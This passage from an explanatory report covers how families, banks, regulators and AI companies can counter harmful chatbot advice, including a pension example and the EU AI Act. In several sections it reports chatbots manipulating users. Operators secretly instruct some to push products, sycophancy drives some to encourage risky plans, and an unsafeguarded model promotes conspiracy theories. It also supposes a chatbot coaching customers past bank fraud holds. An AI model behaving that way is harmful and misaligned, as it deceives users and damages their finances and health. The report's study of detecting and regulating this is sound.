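| **Second experiment (903 people)** | |
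| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the AI's effect on beliefs. Factual rebuttals and citations of credible sources were associated with larger changes in belief, but the amount of rapport the AI built was not. Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do as well as the AI if they had comparable evidence available.

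Even a debate did no detectable harm, which seems to contradict the lesson from addiction treatment. But the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, and participants had no relationship with the AI to lose. They had also agreed to finish a study, whereas a father can leave the room. A likely explanation is that a gentle approach keeps him listening, and evidence then changes his mind.

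A conversation may lower someone's belief without lowering it enough to change what they do. In the second experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was still about 66 out of 100, and only 23% of those who had leaned toward believing the theory ended up leaning against it. A father whose confidence in a plan drops from 80 to 66 may well go ahead with it.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment closer to the problem of a misleading AI adviser. The researchers recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards argue for it, which raised belief by 13.6 points. They then told participants that the AI had misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, leaving people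 more sceptical than when they started.

These beliefs were only minutes old, however, and the first chatbot had no chance to reply. People also rated the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative than one that argued against it, and its arguments as stronger. This difference disappeared when the researchers pooled all four experiments, so it may depend on the model.

Other corrections have faded faster. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in four countries that still had an effect after two weeks, and COVID-19 corrections whose effects disappeared within weeks. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people were 21 percentage points more accurate at judging news items with an AI's help. But by the fourth week, when they judged new items without help just after using the AI, their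 accuracy had fallen by 15.3 points, mostly because they missed fakes. A relative who uses a second chatbot to correct the first may therefore fix one belief but leave the person more dependent on chatbots.

### A daughter, her father and his pension

Suppose a 65-year-old man has a workplace pension that will pay him £9,000 a year for life, rising with prices. He can give it up for £180,000 to invest, and a chatbot has advised him to. His daughter thinks this is a mistake but doesn't know whether the chatbot has a hidden incentive.

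She raises it when they are alone, and begins by asking what moving the pension would let him do. He says he wants to leave something to his grandchildren, and that the chatbot forecasts 7% annual growth for the investments. Her question brings out the need behind the plan. Peter Lichtenberg, who developed the financial-decision questionnaires, told AARP that scammers exploit victims' unmet needs, and CRAFT similarly has relatives ask what the person gets from drinking. Researchers have tested CRAFT only as a whole, so nobody knows how much this question contributes.

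She doesn't tell him he has been fooled, mock him for asking a chatbot, or demand his phone. The 1999 addiction trial supports this restraint, and so do the accounts of fraud victims' families, though these are only testimony. She also tells him that her advice to keep the pension goes against her own financial interest, because she will probably inherit less if he does. This makes it harder for him to suspect, or for the chatbot to suggest, that she is protecting her inheritance.

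Next she asks if they can read the conversation together, and what the chatbot said he would be giving up. It hardly mentioned the guaranteed income. She lets him find this himself, because the psychologist Anthony Pratkanis advises relatives to plant doubts and let the person reach their own conclusion. His advice is expert opinion that no trial has tested.

Then she offers one fact that bears on his reason. If the investments only matched inflation after charges, withdrawing £9,000 a year in today's money would use up the £180,000 in 20 years, when he is 85. For the money to last until he is 95, the investments would have to earn about 2.8% a year above inflation, after charges, and more if he is to leave money to the grandchildren. A 7% return might well be enough, but nobody guarantees it, whereas the pension is guaranteed for life.

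The conspiracy experiments are the best evidence for this step, although they concerned beliefs about public events rather than personal decisions. In *Just the Facts*, participants who had previously heard only weak arguments against their theory changed their minds less. That is a correlation, but it gives her a reason to choose her facts carefully, since a string of vague objections could make her father more likely to dismiss a good one.

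He will probably take her point back to the chatbot, so she suggests they do it together. She asks it what return the plan needs and what happens if he lives to 95, and they check its answers in a spreadsheet. If he has a serious illness she didn't know about, the transfer may be reasonable, and she should be willing to say so.

She proposes that he sign nothing for two weeks, rather than drop the plan, after checking with the pension provider that no quotation will expire before then. He chooses the exact date, which leaves the decision to him and should provoke less reactance than a bank's hold on his payment. The FINRA Foundation recommends a delay between the prompt to pay and the payment, but has not tested this. Experiments on advisers with conflicts of interest give it some support, because people resisted bad advice better when they had time to think.

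For the two weeks, she suggests calling the pension scheme to confirm the figures and meeting an adviser who charges by the hour. If he has an old friend who knows about pensions, that friend may be the best person to suggest the meeting. Pratkanis advises families to ask who the victim would listen to, which may not be the person with the most authority. Federal officers, for example, did not sway Helm's mother. In the Dutch fraud survey by Junger and colleagues, 9% of victims thought that consulting other people could have saved them, and one wished they had talked to their family before investing.

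If he refuses all of this, she asks him to tell her before he signs, and she tries again another day. In the 1999 trial, drinkers who entered treatment usually did so after their relatives attended four to six sessions, so one failed conversation is a poor reason to give up or to threaten him.

### When the chatbot is still available

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods while the person could keep consulting the AI adviser. A daughter might talk to her father for an hour, but he can still consult the chatbot when he starts to worry at midnight.

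The existing research covers only parts of this problem. Alcohol remained available throughout the CRAFT trials, but it can't respond to a relative's arguments the way a chatbot can. The conspiracy believers still held weaker beliefs after two months around whatever had first convinced them, although most of those influences would not have answered them personally. Among people who said that most of those close to them agreed with the theory, belief also fell by about 7 points more than in the comparison group. Romance scammers do answer their victims every day, and families in those cases describe failing repeatedly. A relative can therefore expect less success than the trials suggest, especially if the person is emotionally attached to the chatbot.

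Unlike a scammer, an ordinary chatbot may correct bad advice once the father adds facts he left out. A chatbot whose operator has told it to sell the investment will probably give a new argument for the same product. But if the recommendation doesn't change, the daughter still can't be sure the chatbot was told to sell, because good advice would also stay the same after her objection.

A daughter whose father trusts a chatbot can prioritize steps that will still help after he next talks to it, such as booking him an appointment for Thursday and getting a letter from the pension scheme stating what he would give up. The effect of an argument may not last, because the chatbot can reply to it within seconds.

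## What does the record of banks and consumer protection show?

A bank can delay a payment that a chatbot has persuaded a customer to make, because the bank receives the instruction before the money leaves. It doesn't have to refute the chatbot's advice, judge the conversation, or even know that the conversation took place.

Banks and regulators have long acted as third parties against fraud, and nearly all of their evidence concerns human fraudsters. Most of the figures are institutions' own counts of the money they saved, which assume that customers would have lost everything the bank stopped them from sending and didn't send it another way later. Before-and-after comparisons are better, although other things may have changed in the meantime. The closest thing to a controlled trial is a study of staff training in American banks.

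### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

FINRA, the body that regulates American brokers, has two rules designed for customers who may be under somebody's influence. Both took effect in February 2018. One of them, Rule 4512, requires firms to make reasonable efforts to get the name and contact details of a trusted contact for a customer's account, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 17-11*. The customer can decline to name anyone, and the contact gets no power over the money.

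Rule 2165 lets a firm place a temporary hold if it reasonably believes that someone has financially exploited the customer, is doing so or will try to. It covers customers aged 65 or over, and younger adults with an impairment that leaves them unable to protect their own interests. A hold works like this:

1. A supervisor, compliance officer or lawyer whom the firm has authorised in advance places the hold.
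2. The firm immediately reviews the facts behind its suspicion.
3. Within two business days, it notifies the trusted contact and everyone authorised to trade on the account, unless it can't reach them or suspects them of the exploitation.
4. The hold lasts up to 15 business days. The firm can add 10 more if its review supports the suspicion, and another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court.

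The maximum is therefore 55 business days, or about 11 weeks. Amendments in March 2022 added the last 30 days and extended the rule from withdrawals to trades (JD Supra, 2022). A firm can now delay the sale of a customer's shares as well as the payment that would follow.

The rule permits holds but doesn't require them, and there is little evidence of how much money they save. Before the amendments, FINRA reviewed its protections for older investors and called them helpful and effective, but it based that judgment on feedback from firms and other interested parties, not on a comparison of losses. When a customer is following a chatbot's advice, the trusted contact may be the most useful part of the procedure, because that person may know whether the plan is sudden.

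### Training the staff who meet the customer

A hold depends on somebody noticing a problem. AARP, the American organisation for older people, developed an online course called BankSafe to teach bank and credit union staff to spot problems. In 2018 it tried the course with 1,816 employees from 82 institutions, and researchers at Virginia Tech compared those who took it with a control group.

Over six months, bank employees trained to help prevent financial exploitation saved customers an average of $865 each, while untrained employees saved $70, according to Virginia Tech's *Specialized bank employee training can help thwart financial exploitation of older Americans* (2019). The trained employees also reported more than four times as many suspected cases. Their scores on a test about financial exploitation rose by 133%, compared with 33% for the control group.

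The difference is large, but neither organisation's summary mentions random assignment, so the staff or branches that took the course may have been more motivated to begin with. A few employees who each stopped a very large withdrawal may also account for much of the $865 average. The results don't show how many customers with legitimate transactions the trained staff delayed. As with the students whom Harries and colleagues trained, some of the extra reports may have been false alarms.

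AARP has since published much larger savings totals for BankSafe. The totals add little evidence because AARP estimates them from the average savings in the 2019 study and from self-reported account data.

Under Britain's Banking Protocol, staff in bank branches and post offices learn the warning signs of fraud and call the local police when they suspect it. Officers can come to the branch while the customer is still there. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, describes two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters and returned to their branch after the company asked for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both roofers.

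By the industry's own count, the scheme prevented £58.8 million of losses in 2025 through 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call. Police made one arrest for every 88 calls. Prevented losses were similar in 2023, at £54.7 million, according to Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023*. The scheme's reach is limited because it depends on a customer walking into a branch. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice on a phone will often pay on the same phone, where branch staff can't spot warning signs.

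The police can also warn a bank before any suspicious payment is made. UK Finance reports that forces sent payment firms 741 notices in 2025 about customers whose circumstances made them more vulnerable to fraud. From these notices, a bank can learn some of what a relative would know about the customer.

### Warnings and delays at the moment of payment

Most customers never meet a member of staff, so banks put warnings on the payment screen. British banks also check whether the name the customer typed matches the name on the receiving account. This alerts a customer who thinks they are paying their solicitor but has a fraudster's account number. It doesn't help a customer who knows whom they are paying but has a bad reason to pay.

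Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, reports that some banks used to show these warnings for any payment above a certain amount, but now choose them based on the customer's risk and the type of scam they suspect. The evaluation doesn't separate the effect of warnings from that of the banks' other measures. But banks told the evaluators that in riskier cases, specialist staff often had to speak to the customer directly to "break the spell". This suggests that on-screen warnings are often not enough for the customers most at risk.

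Another weakness of warnings on payment screens is that they have to be more general than DISARM's alerts were, because a bank can only guess at what the customer has heard.

Since October 2024, British payment firms have also been allowed to delay a payment for up to four business days, rather than completing it by the end of the next business day as they normally must. To do this, a firm must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer, and must need the time to contact the customer or a third party such as the police. It normally has to tell the customer that the payment is delayed and why.

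The effect of delays is as hard to isolate as that of warnings. One firm told Frontier Economics that it had begun holding riskier payments and that its losses were about 50% lower than forecast. But it had also introduced new detection models, clearer name checks and more warnings. The 50% is the firm's own figure, and the forecast may have been too high.

### How scammers prepare victims for the bank's questions

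Questions from the bank help only if the customer answers honestly. A scammer may tell the victim beforehand what the bank will ask and what to say, which investigators call coaching. The scammer might have the victim describe an investment as a payment for building work, or insist that nobody suggested it. Some scammers say that bank staff are part of the fraud, so that each question seems to prove the scammer right.

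*Consumer Scams*, an interview published by Outseer, which sells fraud-detection software, advises staff to remember that a customer they stop is acting as the scammer's agent at that moment. This is a practitioner's opinion and doesn't show how often scammers coach customers.

Victims can also avoid the questions. Frontier Economics found some evidence that fraudsters now have victims make several small payments instead of one large one. In AsiaOne's *Elon Musk 'needed' her to save his business*, two Singaporean sisters say their mother sent scammers S$1,000 to S$2,000 at a time so the transfers would not look suspicious.

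The strategic use of evidence may also work on coached customers if staff ask them to explain the payment before revealing what the bank knows about the recipient. A customer who has learned to say "building work" may not have an answer ready when asked what the builder quoted. A trusted contact is also useful because the scammer has probably not coached them, and a delay holds the money whatever the customer says.

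A chatbot could coach a customer without a scammer being involved. A customer whose payment is on hold could ask it how to get the payment released, and it could draft persuasive answers to the bank's questions simply because it is helpful. The customer could also truthfully say that nobody had told them to make the payment, so staff should ask whether an AI recommended it.

### Making banks refund the victims

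Britain has also tried to give banks a stronger reason to look for fraud. Since October 2024, they have had to refund most customers who are tricked by a fraudster into sending a payment within the country. The customer's bank must normally refund them within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money pays half of the refund. A bank can refuse a claim if the customer was not cautious enough, for example by ignoring a relevant warning, unless a vulnerability affected the customer's ability to protect themselves.

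Frontier Economics compared losses before and after the change. The value of these scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Banks had to comply at the same time, so there was no control group. But the firms whose accounts had received the most fraud relative to their total payments improved the most. The five firms with the highest fraud rates cut them by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by at most 23%. A financial incentive should produce this pattern, although unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own.

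The evaluators then set the fall in fraud against its costs.

| Annual change | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 |
| Extra costs to payment firms | 44 to 56 |
| Estimated further fall in scams that victims had not yet reported | 18 |
| Rise in losses from payments abroad, which the refund rules don't cover | 39 |

The first two rows give a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Including the other two gives a range from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. The second range assumes that the refund rules caused the whole rise in fraud abroad, which nobody can establish. It also assumes that fraud would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 level, though it might well have grown.

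Losses to scams in which customers authorised the payment rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, according to the industry's own figures from UK Finance (Recamara, 2026, *Phone scams cause 28% of APP fraud losses*). This seems to contradict the evaluation, but the two counts date scams differently. UK Finance uses the date the bank closes the claim, whereas the evaluators used the date of the payment. Victims of investment fraud may take as long as 18 months on average to report it, so many of the claims closed in 2025 concerned payments from before the change. The evaluators compared only scams reported within six months, so their figures are weak evidence about investment fraud, the kind most similar to a chatbot's bad advice about savings.

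The share of losses that customers got back rose from 54% to 65%, again in a before-and-after comparison. The regulator's figure is 88%, but it excludes claims that banks considered ineligible. A customer's chances still depend on the bank, since individual firms refunded between 21% and 94% of losses, though some of that gap comes from differences in how they keep records.

Some critics had predicted that customers would become careless if they could get their money back. The Payment Systems Regulator says there is no evidence of this, and banks refused only about 3% of claims for lack of caution. But only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew about the policy, and the rest could not have become careless because of it, so the prediction has not yet been properly tested.

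The refund rules seem to work much as liability did in Dulleck and colleagues' laboratory market. Banks could already look for accounts that receive stolen money before the rules, but one told the evaluators that it would not have made major changes to those checks at that time without them.

### Singapore's restriction orders

A refund comes too late for people who insist that they have not been deceived. To protect them, Singapore passed the Protection from Scams Act in January 2025, which lets the police restrict a person's bank accounts against their will. Victims made the transfers themselves in 86% of scams reported in the first nine months of 2024, according to TRT World's *Singapore anti-scam law lets police freeze bank accounts*. The minister who presented the law told parliament that it would give the police more time to convince victims that they are being scammed, with help from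 their families.

According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025), a police officer can issue a restriction order only if they reasonably believe that someone will transfer money to a scammer, withdraw cash to give to one, or borrow for a scammer's benefit, and that the order is necessary to protect that person. The officer may consider facts from the person and their family. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) adds that the police look at whether the victim has already sent money and is still in touch with the scammer. The police can issue an order only after other attempts to convince the person have failed.

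The order normally goes to Singapore's seven main retail banks, so the victim can't avoid it by switching to another large bank. The police can include a smaller bank if they suspect the victim will use an account there. The order blocks transfers, use of cash machines and all credit, including cards and loans. The victim must apply to the police for money to cover daily expenses and bills.

An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, by 30 days each time, for a maximum of 180 days. They can cancel it earlier if they decide the danger has passed. The person, or anyone who shares an account with them, can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

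The police have used this power much less than the government expected. Stomp's *Singapore police can now control scam victims' bank accounts* reports that, before the law took effect in July 2025, the ministry had said there could be 10 or more orders a month. The police issued 18 in the first year, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The threat of an order may have persuaded some people to stop, or the police may have been reluctant to use such a strong power, but the count doesn't show which.

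*Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026), the Ministry of Home Affairs' reply to a question in parliament, gives slightly more detail on the first 12 orders. By mid-February 2026, the police had lifted one because they thought the person was no longer in danger, two had run for the full 180 days, and nine were still in force. Ten of the 12 people had asked for money for daily expenses, and the police had approved it. The member of parliament had also asked about milder restrictions, such as a limit on each transfer. The minister replied that the government was not giving this priority because banks would have to make major changes to their systems.

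The two sisters' mother, who was 75, received the first order. She believed she was helping Elon Musk save his company and had sent about S$600,000 over three years to scammers who used AI to impersonate him on video calls. When the police restricted her accounts, she contacted an estate agent to sell the family home. Her husband refused to let her, and she told him she wanted a divorce. Doctors diagnosed her with psychosis in late 2025.

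The order ran out in January 2026. It had given the family time to plan their finances, but it had not changed her mind, and she was still talking to "Musk" when her daughters were interviewed that March. Because of her illness, the daughters could activate a power of attorney that lets them manage her money. If she had been deceived but mentally well, they might have had nothing to replace the order when it ended.

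AsiaOne also describes a man in his seventies who had put S$8,000, most of his savings, into a fake trading app. An officer spent more than two weeks trying to convince him, by phone and in person, that the app was fake before the police restricted his account in November 2025. The man pointed to the S$80,000 in profits the app displayed. He changed his mind in January, when he tried to withdraw the money and couldn't. The restriction probably helped by limiting how much he could lose before then.

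Neither two cases nor the national figures can show how well the law works. Scam losses in Singapore were 17.9% lower in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but a handful of restriction orders could hardly have caused that drop. The government had also introduced caning for scammers, new duties for online platforms and stricter bank checks.

The Singapore Police Force reaches far more people with a much milder tool, the text message. In the first half of 2026, the police and several banks texted more than 9,180 people who appeared to be victims of ongoing scams. The police say this averted S$99.5 million in losses, or nearly S$11,000 per person. They can't know how much these people would otherwise have sent, but texting is cheap and leaves the decision with the customer.

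### Cooling-off periods and compulsory legal advice

Consumer law often gives buyers time to change their minds. Americans can cancel many doorstep sales within three business days, and British shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days. Few people use these rights. Most may be satisfied, but a buyer who still believes the salesperson sees no reason to cancel, and one who has doubts must act before the deadline.

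A waiting period before a transaction takes effect doesn't require the customer to do anything. Singapore's main retail banks now impose one when a customer raises a transfer limit or changes their contact details. The police brief describes this as a chance for victims to reconsider but gives no figure for how many have.

The courts have tried to protect people by making sure someone independent explains the decision to them. The leading English case is *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge* (2001), in which the House of Lords decided eight appeals together. In each, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or those of his business, and later said he had pressured her into it.

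Under *Etridge*, a bank must take precautions whenever someone guarantees the debts of a spouse, or of another person with whom they have a similar non-commercial relationship, even if there is no evidence of pressure. When a wife guarantees her husband's debts, the bank writes to her directly, explains why it wants her to see a solicitor and asks her to choose one. It gives the solicitor the main facts about the loan and the husband's existing debts. The solicitor then meets her without her husband, explains in ordinary language what she could lose, tells her she has a choice and asks whether she wants to go ahead. The bank can normally rely on the solicitor's written confirmation that this has happened.

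This procedure deals with ignorance better than with influence. The judges recognised that a person can fully understand a transaction and still be acting under undue influence. A wife who fears her husband may listen to an excellent explanation and sign anyway. The solicitor's letter also protects the bank, because it makes the guarantee harder to challenge.

Court cases are a poor guide to how often a solicitor's advice helps, because they involve guarantees that people signed and later disputed. A wife who refuses to sign after seeing the solicitor has nothing to take to court. Sah and colleagues' findings on deciding in private give some indirect support for meeting the wife alone. A solicitor can ask a husband to wait outside, but a client who uses a chatbot can consult it again on the way home.

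### Which of these tools could catch bad AI advice

Most of the stronger tools require someone to have done wrong. To intervene, an American broker must believe that somebody is exploiting the customer, and the Singapore police must believe that a scammer will benefit. British refunds cover payments that went to the wrong person or for a purpose the customer did not intend. A fake investment that a criminal promotes through a chatbot could meet all of these conditions.

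Ordinary bad advice probably meets none of them. The worse index fund, for example, would count as a genuine product sold on its stated terms. If a chatbot encourages a risky plan out of sycophancy, perhaps no one gains from it. The British rules also exclude both disputes about product quality and payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, where someone following a chatbot's investment advice might well send money.

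Protection that people set up in advance avoids this problem, because nobody has to prove anything about the adviser. By June 2026, about 589,000 customers of Singapore's banks had used a service called Money Lock to put nearly S$49 billion of savings out of reach of online transfers. Since early 2026, members of the country's compulsory savings scheme have also been able to name two people to receive copies of notifications about important transactions. The banks and the scheme intended these services to protect against scams and stolen passwords, but they would work equally well when a chatbot recommends an unwise withdrawal. They won't help people who didn't set them up because they never expected to need them.

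Rules that apply to every transaction of a certain kind don't depend on anyone being suspicious either. In Britain, anyone who wants to give up a guaranteed workplace pension worth more than £30,000 must first take advice from a regulated adviser. The father with the £180,000 pension would have to see one even if his daughter had noticed nothing. Similarly, under *Etridge*, the relationship and the guarantee are enough to require the bank to act. These rules slow down many sensible decisions as well as bad ones, so they make most sense for decisions that are rare, large and hard to reverse.

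A delay is also more useful if someone who can check the plan, such as an adviser or a trusted contact, gets involved before it ends. The woman who believed in "Musk" had six months, but she could talk to him throughout. Someone who spends a four-day payment delay talking to the same chatbot may be more determined by the end of it.

All of these tools work only when there is a transaction, and many harmful decisions don't involve one. An employer who receives a resignation letter has no duty to ask who suggested resigning. A patient can stop taking a medicine without telling anyone. A pharmacist may notice weeks later that the patient hasn't collected a prescription, but some patients keep collecting pills they no longer take.

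A person can cut off a sister by ignoring her calls, and no institution has to approve it. For decisions like this, the conversation with the AI may be the only warning, and the AI company may be the only third party that can see it.

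## What can AI companies and regulators do?

When a chatbot encourages someone to stop taking a medicine, the company behind it may hold the only record apart from the user's own. Often there are two companies: the developer that trained the model and the operator that built a service on it. Between them they may hold evidence that outsiders rarely see:

- the standing instructions that the model received
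- the full conversation, including parts the user has forgotten or would rather not show
- the conversations of other people who asked similar questions
- the contracts that determine who earns money from the user's choice

The model's instructions are probably the most valuable evidence. In Google DeepMind's simulated conversations, the model used manipulative tactics far more often when researchers told it to promote one side, so someone who reads the instructions can learn a lot before reading any conversations. They can also ask the same model the user's question many times, with and without the instructions. If the model usually picks the better index fund without a bank's instructions but not with them, that is strong evidence that the instructions caused the bad advice.

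Steering that comes from training doesn't appear in the instructions, but a company may be able to detect it by comparing the advice given to many users. The gap between the investment advice given to women and to men is an example.

Neither the developer nor the operator necessarily has all the relevant information. The developer may see a shop's instructions to the model but not the contract under which the shop earns a commission. The developer sees nothing if the operator runs a freely available model on its own computers.

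### When the company gains from the steering

An operator that tells its chatbot to promote a fund earns money when the chatbot succeeds, so it has little reason to warn the customer. The developer's conflict of interest is less direct. Operators pay the developer, and if it questions them too closely, they may switch to a competitor that asks fewer questions. The developer itself may gain from sycophancy, because people return to a chatbot that agrees with them.

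Developers also have reasons to act, because a scandal at one operator could cost them far more than that operator pays in fees, and the law may hold them partly responsible. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, tell developers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation and to forbid it in their terms of use. In an example about software that reads emotions, the Commission also expects a developer to step in once somebody reports misuse. The same reasoning seems to apply to steering, so a relative with a worrying transcript should send it to the developer as well as the operator.

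### ChatGPT's Trusted Contact

The clearest case of an AI company alerting a third party concerns suicide and self-harm. On 7 May 2026, the company began to roll out the feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works like this:

1. An adult user opens the settings and nominates one other adult.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
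3. Automated systems look for signs that the user may be talking about self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. If the systems find such signs, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the situation. OpenAI aims to finish this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app. It gives the general reason and a link to advice, but no transcript or details of the chat.

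Either person can end the arrangement at any time. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a help page, adds that the feature works only on personal accounts, not those from an employer or university. It warns that an alert may not reflect what the user is feeling.

Many users may not know that Trusted Contact exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Rhitu Chatterjee asked several ChatGPT users, and none had seen a notice about it. A producer who opened a new account saw no notice either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice assistant about the feature, which did not yet work in voice conversations, it suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" mention the feature to someone who types about suicidal thoughts, but by then the user is already in distress, and the contact still has a week to reply. American brokers, by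 contrast, have to ask their customers for a trusted contact.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. There seem to be no public figures on how many alerts the company has sent, how many were mistaken or how often the system missed someone in danger. NPR estimates from OpenAI's data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. If most of them signed up, even a low error rate could affect many people.

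Specialists gave NPR mixed opinions. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would ideally offer the feature to every user before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention charity, found it fairly simple to set up and said people in her focus groups had asked for something similar. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, pointed out that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, which may stop them from nominating anyone. Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her family, might not have nominated anyone.

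Trusted Contact does not alert anyone to bad advice on money, medicine or relationships. If a man gave up his pension on ChatGPT's recommendation, his daughter would not be told, even if he had named her as his contact. Extending the feature would be difficult because it checks for danger in what the user writes, and steering happens in the chatbot's replies. OpenAI would have to report on its own product, and its reviewers would need to understand pensions and prescriptions. An alert without a transcript would also give the daughter little to check.

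These alerts could also violate users' privacy. If a woman has named her husband as her trusted contact and asks a chatbot whether to leave him, an alert about her relationship would go to the person she most needs to keep it from. If companies extend these alerts, users should be able to choose a different contact for each subject and turn off alerts for any subject.

OpenAI already alerts parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if the teenager shows signs of acute distress. Meta announced in February 2026 that Instagram would alert parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for suicide-related terms, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. Instagram's alerts respond to searches, so they are only loosely comparable to alerts about conversations with an AI.

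### The European ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the law that most directly addresses manipulation by AI. An authority has to establish four things:

1. A company put the AI system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques had the aim or the effect of substantially impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
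4. That decision caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

The authority doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the original proposal covered only systems meant to change people's behaviour, and that legislators later added systems that have this effect unintentionally. The Commission's guidelines also cover manipulation that a model learns in training, for example because human raters rewarded it. Sycophancy could therefore fall under the ban. But the guidelines exempt "merely incidental" manipulation if the company has taken suitable precautions, and they usually exempt honest errors too.

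The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. In the index-fund experiment, a saver paying in 100 units would end up with about 2% less by choosing the worse fund, which is like having about £48,900 instead of £50,000. An authority might well consider that loss too small for one saver, but significant if a bank's chatbot caused it for 100,000 customers. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

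Open persuasion remains legal. The Commission describes it as transparent about its aims and accurate in the information it gives people. The Commission doesn't regard advertising as manipulative in itself. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists some of the Commission's examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, including AI companions designed to be more engaging without manipulating anyone. Authorities will have to decide case by case when an engaging companion starts to make its user dependent.

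A second part of Article 5 bans AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Here an authority must still show significant harm, but not that the system impaired an informed decision. This part could help an older man whose chatbot exploits his failing memory. The Commission doesn't count loneliness as one of these vulnerabilities, although the general ban may cover a chatbot that exploits it.

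Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to a national authority, so a daughter could report the chatbot her father uses. There are now also a Complaint Tool and a confidential Whistleblower Tool, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An employee who has read a chatbot's instructions may have better evidence than any of its users.

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation, in Article 5, has applied since February 2025, but authorities formally gained the power to enforce it only on 2 August 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels*. There seems to be no published decision against a company for breaking it. The examples in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* include chatbots that promote self-harm or violence, which are much more extreme than a chatbot that quietly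 favours an expensive fund.

Responsibility is also split between the Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities, which supervise most other AI systems (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address the risk of harmful manipulation, and the AI Office can demand their documents and run its own tests. But if a bank's instructions cause the steering, the case would probably go to a national authority.

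Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to identify themselves as AI. This doesn't help a saver who knows the adviser is an AI but not that it works for the fund.

### Ordinary consumer law

Older consumer law may be easier to use for chatbots that sell things. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive doesn't require significant harm. An authority has to show that a trader's conduct was unfair and was likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made. The authority doesn't need to prove that any consumer changed their mind, as the European Commission notes in its AI guidelines. The EU's highest court has ruled that accurate information can mislead if the trader presents it in a distorting way.

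That describes the e-book chatbots well, since they steered shoppers mainly through what they emphasised and left out. Article 7 of the directive also treats it as misleading for a trader to hide a commercial purpose that isn't obvious from the context. A shop that secretly told its chatbot to promote sponsored books would have trouble defending itself.

The directive covers dealings between traders and consumers, so it probably doesn't apply when a chatbot with nothing to sell flatters someone into leaving a marriage. Its benchmark is also an average consumer who is "reasonably well informed" and observant, which could count against a customer who missed an obvious label. The court softened this standard in 2024 by accepting that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions.

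National authorities enforce the directive, usually after complaints from consumers or consumer organisations, and consumers can also seek remedies themselves. Britain has similar rules, and since April 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. No authority seems to have published a case about a chatbot that steered customers toward a product.

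### The Federal Trade Commission

The main American equivalent is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a claim, omission or practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decision, according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*. It doesn't have to identify a particular consumer who was deceived, as the campaign group Free Press (2026) notes. Half-truths can count as deception, according to the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle*. Anyone can send the FTC a report, but consumers can't sue under Section 5.

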